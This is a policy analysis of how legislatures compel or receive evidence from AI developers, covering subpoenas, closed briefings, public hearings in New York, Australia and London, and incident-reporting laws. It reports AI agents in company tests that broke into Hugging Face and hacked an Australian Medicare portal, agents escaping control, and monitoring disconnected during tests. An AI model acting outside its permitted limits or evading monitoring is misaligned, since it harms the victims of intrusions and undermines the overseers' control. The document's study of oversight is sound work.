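Congress cannot prosecute these offences itself. A committee can refer a case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring charges.

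### Subpoenas and contempt

Every standing committee in the House and Senate can subpoena testimony and documents. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, usually after notifying or consulting the committee's senior minority member. Almost all Senate chairs need the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote, so a Senate committee investigating an AI developer usually needs broader support than a House committee to compel evidence.

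In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to compel evidence partly because "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". A subpoena must fall within the committee's remit and serve a legislative purpose, but courts interpret that purpose broadly. A committee considering a law on AI incidents could easily justify demanding a developer's logs, but it could not issue a subpoena merely to put the company on trial.

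The Fifth Amendment lets individual witnesses refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. Companies do not have this right, and it generally does not cover the contents of existing documents. If two-thirds of a committee agree, the committee can ask a court to order an individual to testify. Prosecutors then cannot use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness, except in a case about lying or refusing to answer.

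Confidentiality is a weaker reason to refuse to give Congress evidence. Courts have held that a law restricting public disclosure does not entitle a company to withhold documents from Congress. Committees also claim that they can choose whether to respect the confidentiality of legal advice, which matters when a developer asks its lawyers to investigate an incident. A witness who wants to cooperate can sometimes ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives legal cover for handing over confidential material and might help a former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement.

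A developer generally cannot ask a court to cancel a congressional subpoena in advance. To challenge one, it has to refuse to comply and defend the refusal later. It may be able to sue first if a committee demands its records from someone else, such as a cloud provider.

If a witness refuses, Congress can seek a prosecution, sue, or arrest the witness itself. Criminal contempt carries up to a year in prison. The full House or Senate normally votes to send the case to the Justice Department, which claims the right to decline it. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* records that in 2024 the department declined to prosecute Attorney General Merrick Garland after a House referral. His case involved the president's power to keep records from Congress, which a developer could not invoke for its own files. Even a successful prosecution may not produce the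 documents, because its purpose is to punish the refusal.

A civil lawsuit offers a better chance of getting evidence, since a judge can order the witness to comply and punish further defiance. A federal statute lets the Senate bring such suits. The House has no equivalent statute, and its authority to sue is still disputed. The House sued for testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, but after several appeals it agreed to a private interview instead. The interview took place more than two years after the subpoena. A similar delay could make evidence about a particular AI model much less useful.

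Either chamber can have its sergeant-at-arms arrest a witness and detain them until they comply or the two-year Congress ends. This power is called inherent contempt, and neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s.

### Why parliamentary privilege has no close American equivalent

Witnesses before Congress lack the protection that Britain's Bill of Rights gives to witnesses before Parliament. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution protects senators and representatives. It has English roots and was meant to stop the executive and hostile judges from intimidating legislators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Speech or Debate Clause Constitutional Immunity*. American prosecutors can therefore charge a witness over their testimony, whereas Evans doubts that a British court could try a parliamentary witness for perjury.

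American witnesses have other legal protections, but these leave gaps. State common law generally protects them from defamation claims over testimony that is relevant to the hearing, though this is less certain for unsolicited statements. Common law does not clearly stop a developer from suing a witness for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The United States also has no general equivalent of Britain's 1892 Act against punishing witnesses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to Congress, but a warning that a model is dangerous may not involve fraud.

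### Briefings, interviews and closed sessions

The Congressional Research Service calls informal and voluntary methods the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. Staff often begin by asking a company for documents or a briefing. In a briefing, engineers can explain a test at length, and staff can ask basic questions off camera. But the company chooses what to present, and there may be no transcript.

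Legislators usually request documents by letter. The House members' letter to OpenAI in August 2026 would have put more pressure on the company if it had come from a committee chair with subpoena power, even if the chair never used that power.

Staff can also ask someone for a transcribed interview, which is voluntary and usually unsworn. A deposition is a sworn interview that an authorised committee can compel. In 2025–26 all House standing committees except the Rules Committee can take depositions, as can several Senate committees. House committee lawyers can conduct a deposition without a member present, in rounds that give each party equal time. The witness can bring a private lawyer.

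These private interviews are probably the best way to learn how a developer made a safety decision. Staff can spend hours asking an engineer why a test continued and compare the answers with the logs. They can also learn which employees know enough to be worth questioning at a public hearing. But the public may never see the transcript. The chair and the senior minority member discuss whether to release it, and the full committee decides if they disagree.

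A House committee can vote to close a hearing if open testimony would endanger national security, reveal sensitive law enforcement information, or break a law or House rule. It can also take testimony in private if the testimony might defame or incriminate someone. Trade secrets are not a separate ground for closing a House hearing, although Senate rules allow closure for some confidential commercial information. In a closed session, officials could give members classified results about a model's ability to attack computer networks, and members may then support a law for reasons they cannot explain in public.

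### California

Anyone can register a position on a California bill without an invitation. An organisation sends a position letter through the Legislature's online portal, usually about a week before the committee hearing. In the letter, it can support or oppose the bill, or ask for particular amendments. A consultant on the committee's staff then writes an analysis of the bill, which typically covers existing law, the bill's effects and the arguments on both sides, and ends with lists of supporters and opponents.

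Legislators are much more likely to read the analysis than every letter, so the consultant has considerable influence over which evidence they notice. Ten pages about a safeguard test may become one paragraph, or just the organisation's name in a list. The full letters generally stay in the committee's files, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the summary. A good analysis can also add something neither side emphasised, such as the Assembly privacy committee's point about the missing standards in SB 53.

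At the hearing, the bill's author normally chooses the main supporting witnesses, who may have only two minutes each. Other people who come to the microphone usually give only their name, organisation and position on the bill. Members often vote soon afterwards. A researcher with detailed evidence should therefore get it to the committee consultant before the bill analysis is finished, and use the two minutes for the most important point.

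Bills can still change after these hearings. The appropriations committee places bills that would cost the state more than a set amount on its "suspense file". It later decides many of them in one sitting without testimony, and may require amendments. The state constitution requires the final text to be public for only 72 hours before either house votes on it, which leaves little time to check whether a new definition covers the right incidents.

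When Senate committees first took evidence on SB 53, the bill mainly covered whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener added the main transparency requirements for developers in July 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill and sent it to the Assembly. Companies and researchers can also lobby the governor, who can veto a bill. For example, developers wrote to the governor about SB 1047, an AI safety bill from 2024.

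Other states work differently. New York's legislature, for example, passes most bills without a public hearing.

### New York City

New York City Council hearings are open to anyone who signs up to speak, usually for two or three minutes, and people can send written testimony up to 72 hours after a hearing. A researcher without contacts on the council can therefore give evidence more easily there than in Congress.

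The New York City Council can also compel evidence. The city's charter lets the council's committees require people to attend, question them under oath and demand books, papers and other evidence, provided the subject relates to the city's affairs or the council's own powers. The council's *Committee on Oversight and Investigations* page describes a committee for this kind of work, but the charter gives the power to the other committees too.

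The New York Supreme Court held in *In re Smith* (1940), a dispute over a council subpoena, that the council's investigation was properly authorised, partly because the council had the right to start a referendum on changing the membership of the city's civil service commission. By the same reasoning, the council can point to the ten AI bills it was considering in October 2026, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, to justify investigating AI. A developer could reply that training models in other states is not the city's business, or that state or federal law prevents the city from regulating it. These objections would be stronger against a demand for all of a company's training records than against questions about AI systems that the city uses.

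The New York council needs a court to enforce its subpoenas. *Frank v. Balog*, a case about a different charter, cites an earlier decision that recognised the council's subpoena power and approved the procedure for enforcing it. Under current state law, a judge who finds such a subpoena valid must order the witness to comply and can add costs of up to $50. Defying the judge's order is contempt of court, which is much more serious. In *'These firms owe it to the public'*, Stan (2026) reported that the council had subpoenaed SpaceXAI, the developer also known as xAI, the week before its October 2026 hearing. The company did not attend, and the city said it was taking legal action against it.

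## The case for evidence volunteered by developers

Enforcing a subpoena can take so long that a developer replaces the model before a committee learns anything about it. Supporters of volunteered evidence want legislators to start with what companies offer, such as invited testimony, private briefings and published system cards.

Supporters start from the fact that outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the American policy researcher Ball (2025), lists seven safety tasks for which only a frontier developer could take the main responsibility. They include informing the public about a model's risks and test results, and giving the government models to test before release. Ball proposes rewarding developers for this work by protecting them from lawsuits over customers' misuse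 of their models if they opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies.

Volunteered evidence can also reach legislators quickly. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that if senators held ordinary hearings and took turns asking questions for five minutes each, AI would have "evolved into something new" before they acted (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). A company can arrange a briefing in days. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive planned to brief the administration and lawmakers the following week. By comparison, the British inquiry into AI and human rights took 14 months to produce a report.

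People may also speak more frankly in private. After a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023, Schumer said the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. A related argument is that companies will write less down if they expect to hand over their internal documents. Managers might well put fewer doubts in emails, but compulsion would probably affect logs less than memos, because engineers need logs to run their tests. The most informative records of the Hugging Face break-in were logs of what the agents did and wrote.

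People who favour volunteered evidence don't necessarily favour voluntary rules. In the same June speech, Schumer said companies might not add safeguards if their competitors didn't have to.

### Public testimony in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and called for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that he had dined with dozens of members of Congress the evening before, and that several of them told CNBC they were impressed. The senators also heard from Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had joined other experts in asking AI companies to pause development of more powerful models for six months.

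Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same subcommittee a more specific warning on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study, conducted with biosecurity experts, of whether language models could help someone use biology to cause harm. The researchers looked at difficult steps that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. They found that models could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extending the trend by two to three years, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them unless safeguards were added.

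He described these findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a private briefing. His testimony did not identify the steps, give any scores or explain how the experts judged the models' answers. Senators could ask the other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whether the warning was plausible, but they could not tell from his testimony how close the models were to being dangerous.

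Amodei also admitted that it was hard to understand all the ways a model might misbehave before releasing it widely. This weakens the argument from access, since a developer may have a model for months and still not know what it can do. But his forecast is in the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023), so anyone can compare it with later events.

### The AI Insight Forums

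Schumer held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reconstructed them from official statements and interviews with participants. The first forum had 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and about 60 per cent came from prominent technology companies. More than 65 senators attended, but under the plan described in Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), only Schumer and the three senators who helped him run the forums could ask questions.

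The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with the most serious risks. Its 17 guests included OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry; Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; critics of the industry; and Rocco Casagrande, whose company had been testing developers' models for biological risks. The guests spent an hour on risks and an hour on solutions. Besides the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the forum.

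Schumer began by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. This is a serious claim, but outsiders can't check it because the Senate published no full record of the discussion.

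Senator Schumer's office published *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, which links to the statements guests submitted, including *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) and *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023). Kaplan's statement shows what Anthropic wanted to tell senators, but not how he answered anyone who disagreed with him.

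### Briefings on models that can hack

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified briefings for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. The briefings covered what such models meant for critical infrastructure, as well as a White House memo accusing China of copying American models.

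OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said these meetings helped ensure that Congress was "asking the right questions". The best practical argument for private briefings is probably that staff who have had an hour with a company's engineers can write better questions for a public hearing.

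Anthropic then gave committee members a live demonstration of Mythos on 13 May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that several of the most relevant members missed it, including the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and both the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee and that subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez. Ramirez had to rely on her staff's account, whereas after a public hearing she could have watched the recording. Democrats on the committee were also asking Anthropic for a classified briefing.

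The public knows about the demonstration mainly from two people who spoke anonymously. One told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026) that members had discussed safeguards, but also computing power, Chinese access to chips and Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department. The other, a committee aide, came away convinced that federal agencies needed access to the most advanced models to find and fix flaws. That conclusion is reasonable after watching a model find flaws, but it also suits a company that wants agencies to use its products.

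The same committee also questions developers in public. Its cybersecurity subcommittee put Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president, under oath at a hearing on AI security, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

System cards are the most open form of volunteered evidence, but developers normally publish them when they release a model. Legislators who relied on cards would have learned nothing about the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

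### The dispute over confidentiality

The danger of misuse is the clearest reason for closed sessions. If Amodei had told senators in public which steps towards a biological weapon the models could supply, he would also have told anyone trying to make one. Similarly, if Anthropic used an open hearing to show Mythos breaking into widely used software, attackers could use the same flaw until the software's makers fixed it. A detailed public account of how a company monitors its models could also help someone avoid detection.

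Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Schumer argued in his June 2023 speech that forcing AI companies to reveal their intellectual property would "stifle innovation" and help America's adversaries. He was talking about the algorithms that determine a model's output, and the argument is strong for those. It is much weaker for the date of a security alert, or the fact that staff let a test continue after one, because a competitor would gain little from knowing either.

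Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the forums before they began. In June 2023 they wrote to Schumer to ask for public hearings and for the release of material from senators' earlier briefings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, published in November 2026 after the midterm elections, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators while neither the press nor the public could assess the executives' claims. Rotenberg had testified to the commission on the September 11 attacks, which held public hearings even though its subject was national security. They ask why the Senate couldn't do the same for AI.

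They are right that the forums left too little to test. Publishing the guests' prepared statements helped, but not enough. The Hugging Face case shows why a public record matters. If OpenAI had explained its models' motive only in a classified briefing, the outside researchers who later corrected that explanation might never have known it was wrong, and the staff who heard it might still believe it.

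Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because the press and public understood little about the proposals or why they were needed. This is harder to accept, since Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Miller also records that Senate committees were holding public hearings on AI at the time, including several in the week of the first forum. If the bills needed publicity, those hearings should have helped.

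As a compromise, developers could give committees a public summary with a confidential annex. The summary would state what the company tested, what it found and what kinds of information it left out. The annex would hold the dangerous or commercially valuable details. Amodei did something close to this in 2023, when he described his findings in general terms and offered to share the rest privately.

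It is hard to settle who should decide what goes in the annex. Amodei made that decision himself, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside researchers' report on its agents. A developer knows the material best, but it may treat embarrassing facts as trade secrets. British committees already decide whether to grant requests for confidentiality, and they have no product to protect. But their members may not recognise a dangerous technical detail, and might either publish it or accept every request to be safe.

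An official agency could judge that more competently. General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos, according to Government Executive. The NSA reportedly had access to the model, so its staff could have checked Anthropic's claims. But intelligence agencies tend to classify what they know, which would keep the evidence from most legislators and nearly all researchers.

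The company should probably propose the cuts and give a reason for each, and the committee should decide after taking technical advice. The committee could also require the summary to include basic facts about an incident by default. Legislators need to know when it happened, who knew and whether the company carried on, and those facts seldom help an attacker.

### What legislators heard early, and what they heard late

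Developers gave Congress early warning of what other people might do with their models. In December 2025 Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in its models, told a House panel that AI could lead to cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported his prepared testimony and noted that OpenAI had warned the week before that its future models would probably pose a high cyber risk. Graham testified seven months before the Hugging Face break-in. The April briefings happened while Anthropic was still keeping Mythos from the public.

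These warnings deserve credit, but they were mostly about attacks by criminals and foreign governments. The attackers in July were OpenAI's own agents, running in a test by the company. Developers had already considered this possibility, since Amodei suggested in 2023 that safety tests should measure whether autonomous systems could escape control.

People other than developers sometimes warned Congress first, or more memorably. Amodei pointed out that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate four months earlier. In the same week as the April 2026 staff briefings, a Department of Homeland Security research centre showed members "jailbroken" models, with their safeguards removed or bypassed. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes the closed session. Members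 told reporters that the demonstration gave them new urgency about regulating AI, and one, August Pfluger, called what he saw "very scary".

Legislators learned about the developers' own failures much later. Congress did not hear about OpenAI's agents until July 2026, almost two months after the company's staff saw the first warning signs. According to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, House members then learned from a news report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests, and cited that report in their August letter to OpenAI.

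Private access did not close this gap. Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Whatever he might have told Warner in private, House members still had to ask for themselves. Two weeks later, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

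Some of the delay occurred because nobody at either company had yet established the facts, so a subpoena could not have produced them. But OpenAI staff did know about the early warning signs. The company may have kept quiet deliberately, as models of strategic disclosure would suggest, or it may have thought the events unimportant. In either case, legislators could not ask about the events because they had never heard of them.

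Volunteered evidence is more useful when it points to work that others can check. In June 2026, Meserole (2026), of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, cited AISI's tests of an OpenAI model in his testimony to a House subcommittee. He also cited a largely correct forecast by outside researchers that the best score on a programming test would rise from roughly 60 to 87 per cent in about a year. Members could look up both the forecast and the result, although the score does not measure danger.

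By September OpenAI no longer wanted Congress to depend on companies volunteering evidence. It asked for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A duty to report incidents would cover the kind of evidence that had taken longest to reach legislators, provided that, unlike California's, it applied before anyone got hurt.

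## The case for questioning developers in public and compelling answers

A developer that volunteers evidence also decides what to leave out. Supporters of compulsory questioning want legislators to choose the subjects, put the same questions to every company and publish the answers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee in the House of Commons, and Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, both support this approach and ran large hearings in October 2026.

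Byrne told four developers in September that his committee had found that trust was the core issue, LBC reported. He later told Wired that he wanted the hearing to expose how far the companies disagreed and to show that nobody could rely on voluntary self-regulation, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Menin said the city had to act because the federal government had left AI companies to regulate themselves, CBS News reported. Members of Congress also urged the Speaker of the House to "immediately schedule open hearings with the CEOs" of the largest AI companies, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published in August.

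If a committee asks four companies the same question, readers can compare the answers and see which companies avoided the question. Former staff and victims can also contradict a public answer. If a committee had asked OpenAI in July when its staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission, a well-informed witness would have had to give the date, refuse or lie. Even if the witness had refused, members would have known what to investigate.

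### New York City Council, 5 October

The New York council rarely uses its power to compel witnesses. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) noted in August that Menin often spoke of tougher oversight but had issued no subpoena in her first eight months as Speaker. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta had confirmed in late September that it would appear. SpaceXAI had not answered the council's requests, so Menin subpoenaed it.

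The council called all 51 members to a rare full session and heard the companies under oath, as Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* describes. The hearing lasted nearly ten hours.

Menin asked the four companies to commit to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. She added that OpenAI had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. This was less than Menin had asked for, because OpenAI could still consider a model safe after it failed an outside test. The difference matters because one of the council's proposals would require outside validation. A company could pay $25,000 each time it deployed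 a system without that validation, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026).

No company would give a figure for the chance of a catastrophe. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had worked for four years on measuring risks and had published its view of how likely some threats were. Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not want to be imprecise. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks. Menin concluded that none of them could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best".

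Friend's answer is hard to fault scientifically. An oath deters witnesses from hiding what they know, but nobody knows this number. Graham's answer was more useful because members could follow it up by asking what evidence supported Anthropic's published estimates and how high an estimate would have to be to stop a release.

SpaceXAI wrote to the council that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. The council then announced that it would ask a state court to enforce the subpoena, and two days later the company agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reported that members planned to ask about privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protections.

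Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's director of global government affairs, testified by video on 16 October. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that Menin said afterwards that Castillo Madrid's testimony was not credible. Castillo Madrid had avoided questions about the dismissal of a former employee who also gave evidence. The subpoena produced a witness within 11 days of the missed hearing, apparently without a judge's ruling, but not the answers Menin wanted. It also left open whether a court would accept that how a company trains its models is a matter for the city.

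### Australia, 6 October

The Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI had a specific incident to ask about. OpenAI had set an agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

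OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training. On 10 August, members of Congress had asked the company how often its internal models had acted outside their limits. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after its staff recorded the breach. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to receive security tips from the public.

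AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that the inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined. The company instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew to Sydney and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

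Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. This explains why they didn't call a minister, but it hardly explains why they used a public inbox instead of contacting the agency's security team.

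Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. This was probably the day's most important answer, because it means even the victim of an AI incident may depend on the developer to report it. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

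Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that a review of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" had found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Outsiders cannot repeat the search, but they can compare his statement with any evidence that emerges later.

The Australian government's own delay became clearer only on 23 November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. A committee with only Kwon's testimony could easily have blamed the company for the whole delay. But the papers came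 from the government, so they probably contain little about what OpenAI's staff discussed before sending the email.

### House of Commons, 13 October

On 22 September the BIST Committee published letters inviting Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give evidence. Infobae reported that the letters contained ten questions, on subjects including mandatory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. The companies had a week to say whether they would attend, and the committee asked for written answers before the session.

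UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives examples of the questions, such as whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model, unauthorised replication and signs that human control might be failing. Unlike most of California's categories, none of these requires an injury. But this question and the other published examples invite opinions. The committee would have learned more about the risk by asking how many such incidents each company had recorded in the past year.

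The timetable in the UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed former employees at two o'clock, the companies at three and officials at four. Members could therefore question the companies about the former employees' claims immediately, then ask the officials, including the head of AISI, about the companies' answers. The four companies shared one hour, which left about 15 minutes for each.

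The companies disagreed about mandatory rules. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. When a member asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, he said the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta praised Britain for building on its existing regulators. Cat Little, the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, later confirmed that the whole British system was voluntary for now.

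Some of these positions were already public. OpenAI had called for mandatory safety requirements in September, as TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* noted. Sherman had praised Britain's approach before another parliamentary committee in February, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The hearing put the four positions side by side, so ministers can no longer assume that the industry is united for or against a law.

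MPs learned more when they asked what the companies would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause the model's deployment or training, or withhold it from release, if OpenAI controlled the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both said their companies could not always shut down a model running on another company's infrastructure, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. This helps anyone drafting an emergency shutdown power, because an order to the developer alone might not be enough.

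Duff Gordon also cited OpenAI's decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model as proof that the company took safety seriously. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him as saying the model "didn't refuse enough". The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but MPs could not tell from his answer how often the model should have refused, or how close it had come to passing. In its later report, the committee found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

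### Objections and replies

In October the companies mostly sent policy staff, who may know little about how engineers run the tests. All four sent policy executives to London, and in New York only Anthropic sent someone who runs safety tests. Committees can ask for engineers instead, but an engineer probably would not have had the seniority to commit OpenAI to a new notification policy, as Kwon did.

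Hearings also reward performance. At the SpaceXAI session, Menin said she had found within seconds that Grok, the company's chatbot, would generate sexualised images of her. This was relevant to the company's safeguards but also certain to make news. Byrne's account of his aims is more awkward for supporters of public questioning, because if a chair wants a hearing to show that self-regulation has failed, the companies have reason to treat it as a trial and say as little as possible. Still, anyone who distrusts Byrne's motives can read the answers and draw a different conclusion.

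Lawyers can help witnesses prepare answers that are true but narrow. Almost no later discovery could contradict Dwyer's promise not to release models that OpenAI considers unsafe. An oath is little help against such answers. Members do better with questions about dates, numbers and named decisions, which leave less room for careful wording.

Foreign companies may stay away. Altman refused Australia's request without any apparent penalty. OpenAI still sent a senior executive to Australia, probably to repair relations with the government after its agent broke into a national health scheme. A foreign developer with no such incident to explain would have less reason to come.

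Supporters of compulsion reply that a hearing should be only one part of an inquiry. A committee can begin with written questions that ask for facts, set a deadline and publish the names of companies that don't answer. It can then use the hearing to ask about gaps and contradictions, and order documents if the answers are still incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, a committee could have demanded the alert of 27 June and the advice of the on-call staff who let the test go on. This would have avoided much of the trouble with policy staff and carefully worded answers, because those records already existed and were not written for legislators.

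This approach takes time, and many legislatures still cannot order documents from abroad. Byrne's committee has at least allowed for the time by opening a long-term inquiry the day after the hearing. It intends to write to companies, track their commitments and return to unanswered questions, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A company that gives a vague answer may therefore face the same question months later.

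### A standing duty to report

Legislators can ask about an incident only if they have some reason to suspect it. A standing duty to report reduces this problem by requiring developers to tell a public authority about certain incidents without being asked. Kwon and Duff Gordon both supported such a duty in October, and Australia's government is considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents. In late November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent while seeking an international agreement for developers to report incidents quickly, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

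California's SB 53 already requires AI developers to report safety information to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could matter more than the incident reports because they cover models that the public has never seen.

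New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, defined a safety incident more broadly than the final version does. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have had a reasonable chance of meeting that test. The final version closely follows California's definition, so a similar break-in might not qualify in either state.

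The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified either, since it injured nobody and the data were not sensitive. If it had qualified, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it in California by 27 August. New York's law was not yet in force, but it would have set a deadline of 15 August if OpenAI had determined by the 12th that the breach was reportable. Both dates are well before 10 September, but the reports would have gone to California and New York. Neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which needed the information to fix the flaw. A reporting duty that covered this kind of incident would have to include notifying the victim.

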